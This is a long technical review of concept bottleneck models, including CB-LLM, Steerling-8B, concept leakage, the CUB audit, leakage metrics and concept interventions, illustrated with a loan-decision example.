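The concept names seem more reliable than the labels. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the words typical of each concept. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and human-written names averaged 3.50. The test did not cover whether the labeller had attached the concepts to the right passages.

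### Sorting texts through named concepts

Sun and colleagues build a concept bottleneck large language model (CB-LLM) for classification in five steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. The lists ran from 208 to 476 concepts per dataset.
2. Score every training text on every concept by the similarity method.
3. Correct the scores. Any negative score becomes zero, and so does the score for any concept that ChatGPT listed under a class other than the text's true one.
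4. Train a language model with a concept layer on top to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Set negative concept activations to zero, then fit a sparse linear layer from concepts to classes.

The black box is the same language model, RoBERTa-base, trained to predict the classes directly. The last column below shows results for a bottleneck that stands in for two earlier text designs. Its labels came from Llama 3, an open language model.

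| Texts | Black box | CB-LLM, corrected | CB-LLM, uncorrected | Labels from Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 94.62% | 94.07% | 90.12% | 92.70% |
| Yelp reviews, good or bad | 97.78% | 98.06% | 93.12% | 95.34% |
| News, 4 topics | 95.08% | 94.53% | 90.09% | 89.72% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 99.17% | 99.28% | 98.31% | 98.43% |

The average gap is 0.2 points with the correction and 3.8 points without it. On Yelp reviews, the uncorrected CB-LLM makes about three times as many errors as the black box. In Sun and colleagues' own figures, the uncorrected version is behind the bottleneck with Llama's labels on three of the four datasets, although they write that even this version significantly outperforms that bottleneck.

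The correction uses the true class only during training, so it doesn't inflate the test accuracy, but it does change what the concept scores mean. Suppose a bank trained a model this way on past loans. Every borrower who later defaulted would get a zero for "stable income", even if their income had been stable, and the score would increasingly measure how closely an applicant resembled people who repay. An applicant who challenged a low score by proving that her income was steady would then be disputing something the score no longer measured.

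Crowdworkers read the texts that most strongly activated each concept and rated how well they matched it. The corrected model got a rating of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the model with Llama's labels. An "overpriced" score that had come to also reflect whether the review was bad could still be rated highly, because its top texts would probably be bad reviews that complain about price.

The last two columns are the better guide for a lender or an employer, and they show a gap of 0.7 to 5.4 points. Llama labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset, so some of its gap may come from a shortage of labels. But these tasks are easy for a bottleneck. "Overpriced" nearly settles the verdict of a restaurant review, much as bone spurs nearly settle the grade of a knee, and loan files contain nothing so decisive.

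Sun and colleagues also switched off "overpriced" in the Yelp model, and 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 79 percent of those reviews complained about high prices. The other 564 apparently did not, so unless the checking model was wrong about them, the "overpriced" score was also affecting how reviews without that complaint were classified.

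### Writing text through named concepts

A model that generates text chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a short list of concepts can't determine that choice. For generation, Sun and colleagues therefore add a second layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer, and the output layer reads both. The output layer could then ignore the concepts. To discourage this, they train a small classifier to recover the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to keep the classifier's predictions no better than chance.

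When one concept was turned up in testing, the model wrote text of that kind 76 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Without the extra training, it did so 21 to 69 percent of the time, so the unnamed units had been encoding much of the content.

This version's reported accuracy is within 0.6 points of a black-box Llama 3's on all four datasets. But its concepts are the class labels themselves, such as "sport" or "business", so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by deciding through intermediate concepts.

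The results for fluency are less favorable. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a reference language model finds the text more predictable. It rose from 6.6 to 13.0 on Yelp reviews, from 12.5 to 18.3 on news and from 84.7 to 116.2 on film reviews, but fell from 41.5 to 37.6 on encyclopedia entries. They consider the differences harmless because broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500. That comparison rules out gibberish, but the near-doubling on Yelp still looks like a real loss of fluency.

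### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch with the concepts in place. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February 2026. Like any language model of this type, it turns the text into a hidden state h, a long list of numbers from which an output layer scores every possible word. Steerling first rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

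h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, adds up one vector for each supervised concept, weighted by how active the concept is. The second, û, does the same for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û. Because the output layer is linear, the score for a word y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

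where W_y holds the output layer's weights for that word. In the finished model, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token.

The three parts add up to exactly h, so the concept module itself removes no information before the output layer, as with the invertible mappings used on images. Any loss of accuracy comes from how the developers train the model. They penalise concept scores that miss the labels, penalise overlap between named and discovered concepts, and randomly drop the residual so that the model relies on it less.

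Removing the residual forces the model to predict from its concepts alone. Guide Labs tested this on a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations. Accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent without the residual, compared with 36 percent with it. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half its margin over chance. It still had all its discovered concepts, and a model restricted to named concepts would presumably do worse.

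Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from Steerling-8B after training has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Perhaps the larger model depends less on the residual, but only the smaller trial trained matched models with and without it.

### The same model with and without concepts

For the main comparison in the technical report, the developers trained two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next word and one that, like Steerling, fills in masked words. They trained each kind with and without the concept module. Within a fixed compute budget C they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss, then repeated this at four budgets and fitted a curve:

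lowest loss = a × C^α

Adding the module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-word models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for masked-word models. If the module raised the loss by a constant proportion, only a would have changed. Ten times more compute cuts the loss of next-word models by 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it, and the loss of masked-word models by 11 percent without it and 15 percent with it.

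In the fitted curves, the interpretable models improve faster than the black boxes and would eventually overtake them. The developers think their curve looks too steep because the concept module handicaps the small models, adding 74 million parameters to a smallest backbone of 9 million. They describe the result as "a small, fixed per-backbone offset", but they give its size only as shifts in the fitted exponents, not in loss or accuracy. The fits are equally compatible with a penalty that shrinks as models grow.

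An earlier comparison has the same gap. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, trained models of three sizes with and without the module and found nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. They call interpretability "a fixed tax" and plot it without stating the amount. The design they describe has no residual, which is hard to reconcile with the HellaSwag result. One possible reason is that the later design compresses the discovered concepts to save memory. In the trial model, these concepts could vary in only 256 of the hidden state's 2,304 directions, which leaves more for the residual to supply.

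Guide Labs also did not train a matching black box at Steerling's size. The largest training budget for a model without concepts was about 760 times smaller than Steerling's. Guide Labs predicted Steerling's loss from smaller concept models and came close, with 2.61 predicted and 2.72 measured. The difference of 0.11 is a forecasting error and does not measure how much performance the model gives up for interpretability.

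All these results come from Steerling-8B's developer, Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them because its Clarity platform runs on the model. The model's weights are public, but an outside group would still have to train a matching model without concepts to measure the loss. Steerling-8B appears to be the company's latest language model, since no post title on its blog from June to October 2026 mentions a successor.

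### Steerling against other models

Guide Labs also compares Steerling with six open models of similar size, all of which used more compute. The first column below gives their average over seven benchmarks. The second leaves out GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
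| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The developers say Steerling scores within about 10 percent of these models. That figure refers to the models' average, 57.8, and Steerling scores 6.2 points lower. It trails OLMo 2, which used about four times as much compute, by 15.7 points. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14 to 44 percent after a final training stage with extra maths and code.

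None of these differences measures the effect of the concept module alone. The models learned from different data, and the peers' scores come mostly from their own developers, who may have run the tests differently. Steerling's developers also masked too many words for much of the first training stage, a mistake unrelated to concepts, and the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the final stage restored it. LLaDA also generates text by filling in masked words, yet it scores 10 points higher than Steerling, so that method alone can't explain the shortfall.

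### Whether the named concepts do the work

*Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, objects to training concept scores on concept labels at all. People rely on those scores to inspect the model, but a model trained to produce the expected scores may learn to display them even though they have no causal effect on its output.

The developers answer that the concepts lie on the path to the output. Each concept adds a known amount to each word's score, and changing its activation changes that score by a predictable amount. This is correct as long as the residual stays fixed. But the sum would be just as exact if k̂ were random, because the residual is defined as whatever makes the total correct. An exact sum therefore can't show that the model relies on its concepts.

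The size of the residual is better evidence. In the finished model, named and discovered concepts together account for 87.6 percent of the total absolute contribution, and the residual accounts for the rest. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the concepts' share rises with compute, though Steerling's share was below the 91.9 percent predicted from smaller models. Guide Labs works out what the discovered concepts represent afterwards, from the words each one promotes, as described in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. An employer who needs a decision to rest on a list of lawful criteria would therefore want the share for the named concepts alone.

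A concept's name can still be misleading. The developers give the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. To limit this, they replaced the model's concept scores with the labelled ones about half the time during most of the first training stage. When they phased out the replacement completely in a smaller trial, benchmark scores stayed the same, but the rating for how well the words each concept promoted fitted its name was 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Steerling's final training stage also phased out the replacement, but its rating held at 3.77.

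Even an accurate concept name may be of little help to someone challenging a decision. When a user asked Steerling whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". As expected from the labelling method, these are topics, not claims about the user that a document could disprove. A borrower refused a loan for "high existing debt", by contrast, could bring a letter showing that the description is wrong.

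## Checking that the named concepts carry the decision

A CBM can come close to a black box in accuracy because its concepts cover nearly everything that bears on the outcome, or because information about the outcome reaches the decision without being part of what the concepts mean. In the second case, a small accuracy gap is no evidence that anyone can check the model's decisions. Neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy is enough to distinguish the two cases.

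The extra information either leaks into the concept scores or bypasses them through a side channel, such as the residual term in a hybrid model. A side channel is visible in the model's design, but leakage can occur even in a model that uses only named concepts.

### How a correct score can leak

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers and a model with one concept, "stable income".

| Borrowers | Stable income? | Outcome | Model's score |
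|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Repaid | 0.9 |
| 10 | Yes | Defaulted | 0.6 |
| 20 | No | Repaid | 0.4 |
| 30 | No | Defaulted | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. If the bank rounds the scores to yes or no, the best it can do is lend to everyone with a stable income, which is the right decision for 70 of the 100 borrowers. If it uses the unrounded scores, it can lend to everyone who scores above 0.25 and be right for 90. A final layer flexible enough to approve at 0.9 and 0.4 but refuse at 0.6 and 0.1 would be right for all 100.

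The added accuracy comes from differences unrelated to whether income is stable. Two applicants with equally unstable incomes can get opposite decisions, and the only reason on file is that one has a lower "stable income" score. The score difference could reflect something harmless, such as a new job, or something unlawful to consider, such as the applicant's sex.

Standard training does not prevent this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the concept loss makes each score contain its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the requirement. The paper adds a loss term to make each score predictable from its concept label alone. In the loan example, this term would pull 0.9 and 0.6 towards a common value,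 and 0.4 and 0.1 towards another.

Joint training encourages leakage, but sequential training doesn't rule it out. A network trained without outcome data might give borrowers with patchy payslips an income score of 0.6 because their income is uncertain. If patchy payslips also predict default, the final layer can learn to use that uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that graded scores gave high accuracy even when the concepts were uninformative or empty.

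Scores can also leak information about one another. If the "stable income" score drops whenever an applicant has high debt, the bank's breakdown of the decision counts the debt twice, once as debt and once as income. An applicant who reads the breakdown would wrongly think that her income was a problem as well as her debt.

### When meaningless concepts work almost as well

Researchers have also tested whether the names matter by replacing the concepts with random ones. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary CBM with random concepts classified 89.20 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Two established designs with meaningful concepts, LaBo and the post-hoc CBM, reached 90.93 and 91.15 percent, about 2 points higher.

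*VLG-CBM* (2024) cites earlier research in which random concept sets approached the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the number of concepts grew. The likely explanation is that many concept bottleneck models score a concept by the similarity between the image's features and the concept's vector, so even a random word's score is a measurement of the features. With enough of these measurements, a linear final layer can recover most of what the features contain, whatever the words are.

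When a model uses fewer concepts per decision, their meaning matters more. *Concept Flow Models* proposes a hierarchy of bottlenecks that used 7 effective concepts on CIFAR-10, where LaBo and the post-hoc CBM used about 57. Its accuracy was 91.59 percent with meaningful concepts and 76.46 percent with random ones. A short list still doesn't guarantee that the named concepts carry the decision, since the model in the loan example leaks information through a single concept.

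*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a related test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. A model that decides from the meaning of its concepts should then drop to chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10. A second test gives the final layer the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. Accuracy rose for three designs, including a hard CBM, and fell sharply for the label-free CBM. Part of that fall may be because the label-free model's final layer had learned from graded similarity scores. But a final layer that is less accurate with the true concepts is clearly relying on something else in its usual inputs.

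### An audit of the bird benchmark

Researchers usually judge new CBMs on the 200-species bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. In October 2026, Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues published *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, which traces the source of that accuracy. (CUB is the dataset's usual name.)

The audit first compared one crowdworker's description of each photograph with the standard labels, which are the majority vote for its species. The two agree on only about 82 percent of photograph-concept pairs, and on 84 percent where the crowdworker was most certain. A model that correctly reported what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82 percent for concept accuracy on the standard labels, but the standard models in the audit scored about 95 percent. To do that, a model has to recognise the species and fill in its typical attributes, including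 the colour of legs that are out of sight.

The researchers then tested how accurately birds could be identified from the concepts alone. They gave three kinds of classifier the true labels for each photograph, but no image. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5 percent of the birds, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing and a reported accuracy of over 70 percent for common concept models. The gap between the network and the concept models is too wide to ignore, even though Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5 percent as the middle of a plausible range rather than a ceiling. They do so because the labels are noisy and a network given the image can detect how curved a beak is, while the label records only yes or no.

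They compared a jointly trained CBM with a concept embedding model, which passes several numbers per concept to its final layer. To test whether the decisions came from the concept scores, they froze each model and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the species from that model's scores.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on graded scores | Probe on yes-or-no scores |
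|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint CBM | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Joint CBM | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The concept embedding model is 7 to 15 points more accurate than its displayed scores can explain. A probe on its internal vectors recovered 75.0 and 68.6 percent, so the vectors contain the missing information and the probe was strong enough to find it. The joint CBM's gap is smaller and harder to interpret. Its final layer trained with the rest of the network, so some of the difference may come from how the two classifiers learned.

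Rounding the scores, a common remedy for leakage, makes almost no difference with per-species labels, because the rounded pattern still identifies the species.

### Where the class information enters the scores

To find out how the scores come to contain so much information, the researchers built a series of models that differed in one design choice at a time and probed each model's scores. The most important choice was how much of the photograph each score could use. When the scores could use the whole image, the probe reached 72 percent. When each score had to come from a single patch 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide, the probe reached 43 percent. It reached 32 percent with 17-pixel patches and 16 percent with 9-pixel patches.

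Smaller patches also lowered concept accuracy, from 95.8 percent with the whole image to 90.4, 84.0 and 76.2 percent, since a patch of 9 pixels is too small to show the shape of a wing. The drop from 72 to 43 percent is the most informative comparison because the concepts were still fairly accurate.

Saralajew and colleagues note that 43 percent is close to the 37.5 percent that the true annotations support. The comparison is loose, because the 43 percent comes from a model trained on per-species labels and the 37.5 percent from per-photograph labels. With per-photograph labels, the same local model's scores supported only 25 percent. The networks compared also differ in more than patch size, so the 29-point drop is a rough estimate of how much the wider view contributes.

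Adding the task loss to the local model raised the probe's accuracy from 43 to 55 percent and cut concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent. This is direct evidence that joint training can raise task accuracy by changing what the scores represent.

A further source is the overall strength of the network's response to an image. A standard concept score is a product:

score = length of the image's feature vector × length of the concept's weight vector × cosine of the angle between them

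Only the cosine measures how well the image matches the concept. In a standard CBM, the two lengths accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, task accuracy fell from 40 to 3 percent, so the model had relied heavily on the strength of its response and very little on how well the image matched the concepts.

### Looking in the wrong place

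Even a score computed from one small patch may come from the wrong part of the bird. With the local model, the researchers could check whether the patch that produced each score was near the relevant body part. Under per-species labels, it was for 80 percent of scores for head attributes, but only 18 percent of scores for body attributes. The head is often the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label, so the model used the head to predict the colour of the belly. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body, but scores for tail attributes still came from near the tail only 8 percent of the time.

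In the last test, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score dropped. In the concept embedding model, it dropped by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the model's decision in 19.4 percent of cases. Someone comparing the scores before and after would have seen almost nothing to explain those changes. Blurring can disturb a network in other ways, so some of the changes may have had little to do with the hidden part.

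The local model's scores dropped by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than under a random blur. The two models' scores can't be compared directly because they use different scales, but the local model's scores clearly responded to the evidence. Label-free designs also have this problem. Saralajew and colleagues cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87 to 90 percent of their value after the relevant region was removed.

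### Measuring leakage between scores and outcomes

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the information in a score with the information in the true concept. Entropy, H(y), is the uncertainty about an outcome y. Mutual information, I(a, b), is how much of the uncertainty about b disappears once a is known. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

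CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the true concept and ĉᵢ the model's score for it. In the loan example, 60 borrowers repaid and 40 defaulted, which gives an uncertainty of 0.971 bits. Knowing whether income is truly stable removes 0.125 bits. Knowing the model's score removes all 0.971, because each of the four values goes with a single outcome. The CTL is therefore (0.971 − 0.125) / 0.971, or 0.87 out of a possible 1, even though the concept accuracy is perfect.

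The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison for two concepts, i and j:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the true relationship between concepts avoids penalising a model for scores that reflect it. Debt and missed payments, for example, tend to occur in the same people.

Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models whose ordinary results were almost identical. In one pair, trained on synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they gave the final layers the true concepts, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell to about 33 percent. The leakage scores correctly identified the worse model in every pair.

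Across eight sets of models, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The range was 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure. CTL is therefore the most consistent predictor of the three, but its lowest correlation was on the skin lesion dataset, the only medical one, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss.

The study also found that leakage rose when training gave the concept labels too little weight, and when the scores could express more than the labels, as a graded score can for a yes-or-no concept. Removing relevant concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear final layer increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons where the true relationship was not linear. This is a drawback of choosing a weighted sum because it is easy to read, since the complexity it misses can end up inside the scores.

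A low leakage score can be misleading when the decision bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs, using one training run of each. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based model had by far the lowest CTL, 0.002, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Checking the active concepts and the side channel

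Neither the leakage scores nor concept accuracy shows whether the concepts behind a particular decision are right. A model can raise its concept accuracy by marking rare concepts absent. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) proposes a metric that combines task accuracy with sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive in a given case, and precision, the share of active concepts that are truly present. If a model marks five of the 112 bird attributes as present and two of them are, its sparsity is 96 percent and its precision is 40 percent.

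In the experiments, higher accuracy often meant lower precision, and methods with similar accuracy differed widely in how many of their active concepts were correct. In a study with human participants, Clarity tracked people's trust in a model more closely than the standard metrics did. But people's trust is a weaker test of a model than checking whether its named concepts carry the decision. Precision can also be perfect despite leakage, as it would be in the loan example, where every active concept is correct.

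*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) introduced the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) for models with a side channel. Debot and Marra run the model twice on each case, first normally and then with the side channel's output replaced by an average over the training data, so that only the concepts can distinguish one case from another. The SIS is the share of cases in which both runs give the same decision.

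If a bank found that 600 of 1,000 applications got the same decision either way, the SIS would be 60 percent, and the other 400 decisions would have depended on the side channel. Debot and Marra give a margin of error of 2 percentage points for a test of this size, but the bound they cite gives about 4. Reducing the margin to 2 would require about 4,600 cases. The score should also be compared with a baseline, because if both runs approve 95 percent of applicants, they must agree on at least 90 percent whatever the side channel does. A lender should therefore look at agreement among refusals separately.

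Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts were the digits themselves and so were sufficient. When the researchers penalised disagreement between the two runs, the models relied more on their concepts, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. One model with a linear final layer judged whether a face looked young with 84.94 percent accuracy without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. With the penalty, its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

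The linear models were accurate on the sums only when they depended fully on the side channel, and were very inaccurate when they were independent of it. A weighted sum of yes-or-no digit concepts can't express which combinations make a given total, so the accurate models relied on the side channel for that information. A lender who finds a low SIS should therefore try a more flexible final layer before concluding that concepts are missing.

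### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy and still can't fully explain the outcome. On this view, it is better to let the missing information through in a controlled way.

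Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra part of the model captures everything in the input that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the concepts. Localisation means that each concept's contribution to the decision stays in its own score, so that a person who changes the score changes that contribution. The proposed way to encourage both is to penalise the model during training for wrong decisions it makes after all the concepts are set to their true values.

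The main experiment cut the bird task to 22 concepts. A hybrid model with those 22 scores and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3 percent accuracy, against 47.6 percent for an independently trained CBM without the unnamed units. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the plain CBM. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

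This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts much as a strict one does, but weaker evidence that those concepts carry the decision. The accuracy figures imply that the hybrid was right and the strict model wrong on at least a quarter of the birds, and the 500 unnamed units must be part of the reason. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much several hundred smaller ones add up to. A partial explanation may be enough for a bird-watcher, but it could leave out the reason an applicant was refused.

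Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee that correcting a concept improves the decision, as *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) has since proved.

In the bird audit, Saralajew and colleagues agree that the bird concepts are incomplete, that some leakage can be necessary, and that not every gain in accuracy is a defect. But they argue that a developer should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Parisini and colleagues are stricter. They conclude that if no classifier does well on the true concepts and nobody can supply more concepts, the task does not suit a concept-based approach with the data available.

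These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. Benign leakage can be reasonable for an organisation that wants a more accurate model with some insight into it, but an organisation that must give someone the complete grounds for a decision can't accept leakage unless it also discloses that some of those grounds are unnamed.

### Four tests, in order

The tests below start with side channels, because there is little point in counting the concepts behind a decision that bypasses them.

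1. Probe the scores. Freeze the model and train a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the concept scores alone. Train another on the true concept labels. If the model itself is clearly more accurate than the probe, it is using a side channel, as with the 15-point gap in the concept embedding model. If the probe beats the classifier trained on true labels, the scores contain more than the concepts, as with the 90 and 70 correct decisions in the loan example. Try several kinds of classifier on the true labels, so that a weak one doesn't make innocent scores look leaky.

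2. Make the concepts binary. Round every score to yes or no, retrain the final layer and measure the accuracy again. A large fall means that the decisions depended on the gradations. Not all of that is leakage, because a score of 0.6 may reflect a bank statement that really is ambiguous. And a model can pass this test and still leak if its concept labels depend on the outcome, as the per-species bird labels do.

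3. Hide the evidence. Remove the passages about debt from an application and score it again, then do the same with other passages of similar length. The debt score should move much more in the first case. The model fails if the decision changes while every score stays flat, or if the debt score moves when the applicant's address disappears.

4. Count the concepts used. *VLG-CBM* proposes counting the concepts that have a non-zero weight for each class, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extend the count to individual decisions. They warn that a model is in effect a black box when its most important concepts contribute much less than all the others together. Suppose the five largest of 300 contributions add up to +0.9 and the remaining 295 add up to −1.5. The bank refuses the loan, and the five reasons it would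 naturally print all point towards approval. It is also worth replacing the concepts with the same number of random ones. If accuracy barely drops, the names are not doing much.

For the first and third tests, someone must label concepts, or mark the passages that support them, in a sample of real cases. This costs little compared with labelling a whole training set, but without it a developer can run only the weaker checks.

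Most of the detailed evidence about where the extra information enters comes from one set of bird photographs, with a single crowdworker's opinion of each. Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a general estimate of leakage, and they did not test what happens when a person corrects a score. The bird data also makes a shortcut unusually easy, because a model can identify the species from the head alone and infer all 112 labels from the species. A bank that labels each file separately avoids this problem, unless it adjusts its concept labels to fit the known outcome, as Sun and colleagues did with their text classifiers.

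Leakage also occurs outside the bird data. Parisini and colleagues found it in synthetic data and skin lesion images, and Debot and Marra found heavy use of side channels in models that classify faces. But these studies used images and toy tables, and Debot and Marra leave language for future work. A lender or an employer therefore can't take a leakage figure from this research and has to run the tests on its own files.

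## Correcting concepts at decision time

Concept intervention means replacing a predicted concept with a corrected value and recomputing the decision. If every correction is right, a few can make a CBM more accurate than a model that initially outperformed it. The gain is much smaller when real people make the corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 705 participants. People who could edit the concepts were at most 1 percentage point more accurate than people who could only read them.

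### Replacing a score

The loan officer who cleared the applicant's debt score was following a general procedure with four steps:

1. The first part of the model, g, scores every concept.
2. A person checks one or more scores against the evidence and supplies the right values.
3. Those values overwrite the predicted ones, and the other scores stay as they were.
4. The final layer, f, computes the decision again without any retraining.

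Koh and colleagues stress that correcting a concept changes the model's estimate of that concept and implies nothing about cause and effect. Setting the debt score to 0 gives the model's prediction for an applicant without the debt, but it doesn't show that paying off a debt makes someone a better borrower.

*Measuring What Matters* describes another kind of intervention, in which the user edits the input and the model scores it again. Here the officer would add the applicant's letter to her file. The letter could then change the other scores too, but the debt score might not fall all the way to 0.

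The third step is awkward when f reads logits instead of probabilities. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a debt score of 0.8 becomes 1.39. A definite "no" (p = 0) becomes minus infinity, so someone has to pick a finite number instead. Koh and colleagues represented "absent" with the 5th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data and "present" with the 95th. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes using the logit of a small number ε for "absent" and of 1 − ε for "present" instead.

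The corrected debt logit is −4.6 with ε = 0.01 and −9.2 with ε = 0.0001. In a linear final layer, the same correction would move the total by 6.0 or 10.6 times the concept's weight, so the choice of ε could easily decide a borderline application. A lender would need to fix the rule before seeing any cases, or use a final layer that takes probabilities or yes-or-no values as input.

### What perfect corrections achieve

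Koh and colleagues simulated the human corrector with an oracle, a program that looks up the true concept label. On knee x-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the grading error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. By comparison, the errors of all the uncorrected models they tested, including black boxes, were within 0.025 of a grade of one another.

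The oracle is closer to realistic here than on most datasets, because most of its answers came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus reading. But as described earlier, the x-ray labels depend partly on the grade, so a "corrected" value of zero is some evidence that the grade is low.

The training scheme affected how much correction helped. The independently trained x-ray model did slightly worse than the others before any correction but best once all ten concepts were corrected. Full correction gives its final layer the true concept values it was trained on, whereas corrected values differ from those the sequential and joint models were trained on.

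Correcting concepts can even make a joint model less accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained one on x-rays with a very low weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01), supplying the true concepts slightly increased its error. The model's concept scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and its final layer depended on those drifted scores. Almudévar and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary CBMs when they corrected several concepts at once, and they attribute it to leakage.

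On birds, the joint model came closest to the black box's accuracy of the three CBMs, with an error of 19.9 percent, but it was the only one that correction did not improve. Koh and colleagues then trained a joint model whose final layer read probabilities instead of logits. Its error before correction was higher, at 22.4 percent, but correction reduced it. Correction also helped the independent model more than the original joint model.

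How much corrections help also depends on the form of the final layer. On x-rays, a linear layer benefited less from corrections than a small neural network did, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues call this surprising, and nobody has fully explained it. This is a drawback for lenders, who would usually prefer the linear layer because an applicant can check the sum.

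Correcting a model's concepts accurately can still turn a right decision into a wrong one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that raised the score of every concept labelled as present in an image. Accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 76.5 to 83.2 percent. The corrections fixed about 827 errors and introduced about 439, a net gain of 388 photographs. The ratio was better on ImageNet, where they fixed 7.5 points of errors and introduced 2.2. A bank that corrects an applicant's file could therefore turn her approval into a refusal, even if such corrections improve accuracy on average.

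### Where two accuracy curves cross

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much a model gains from corrections, but a plot of accuracy against the number of corrections per case does. An ordinary black box is a flat line on this plot because it has no concepts to correct. A CBM's line usually starts lower and climbs, and it crosses the black box's line where the gain from corrections equals the initial accuracy gap. The lines of two CBMs can also cross.

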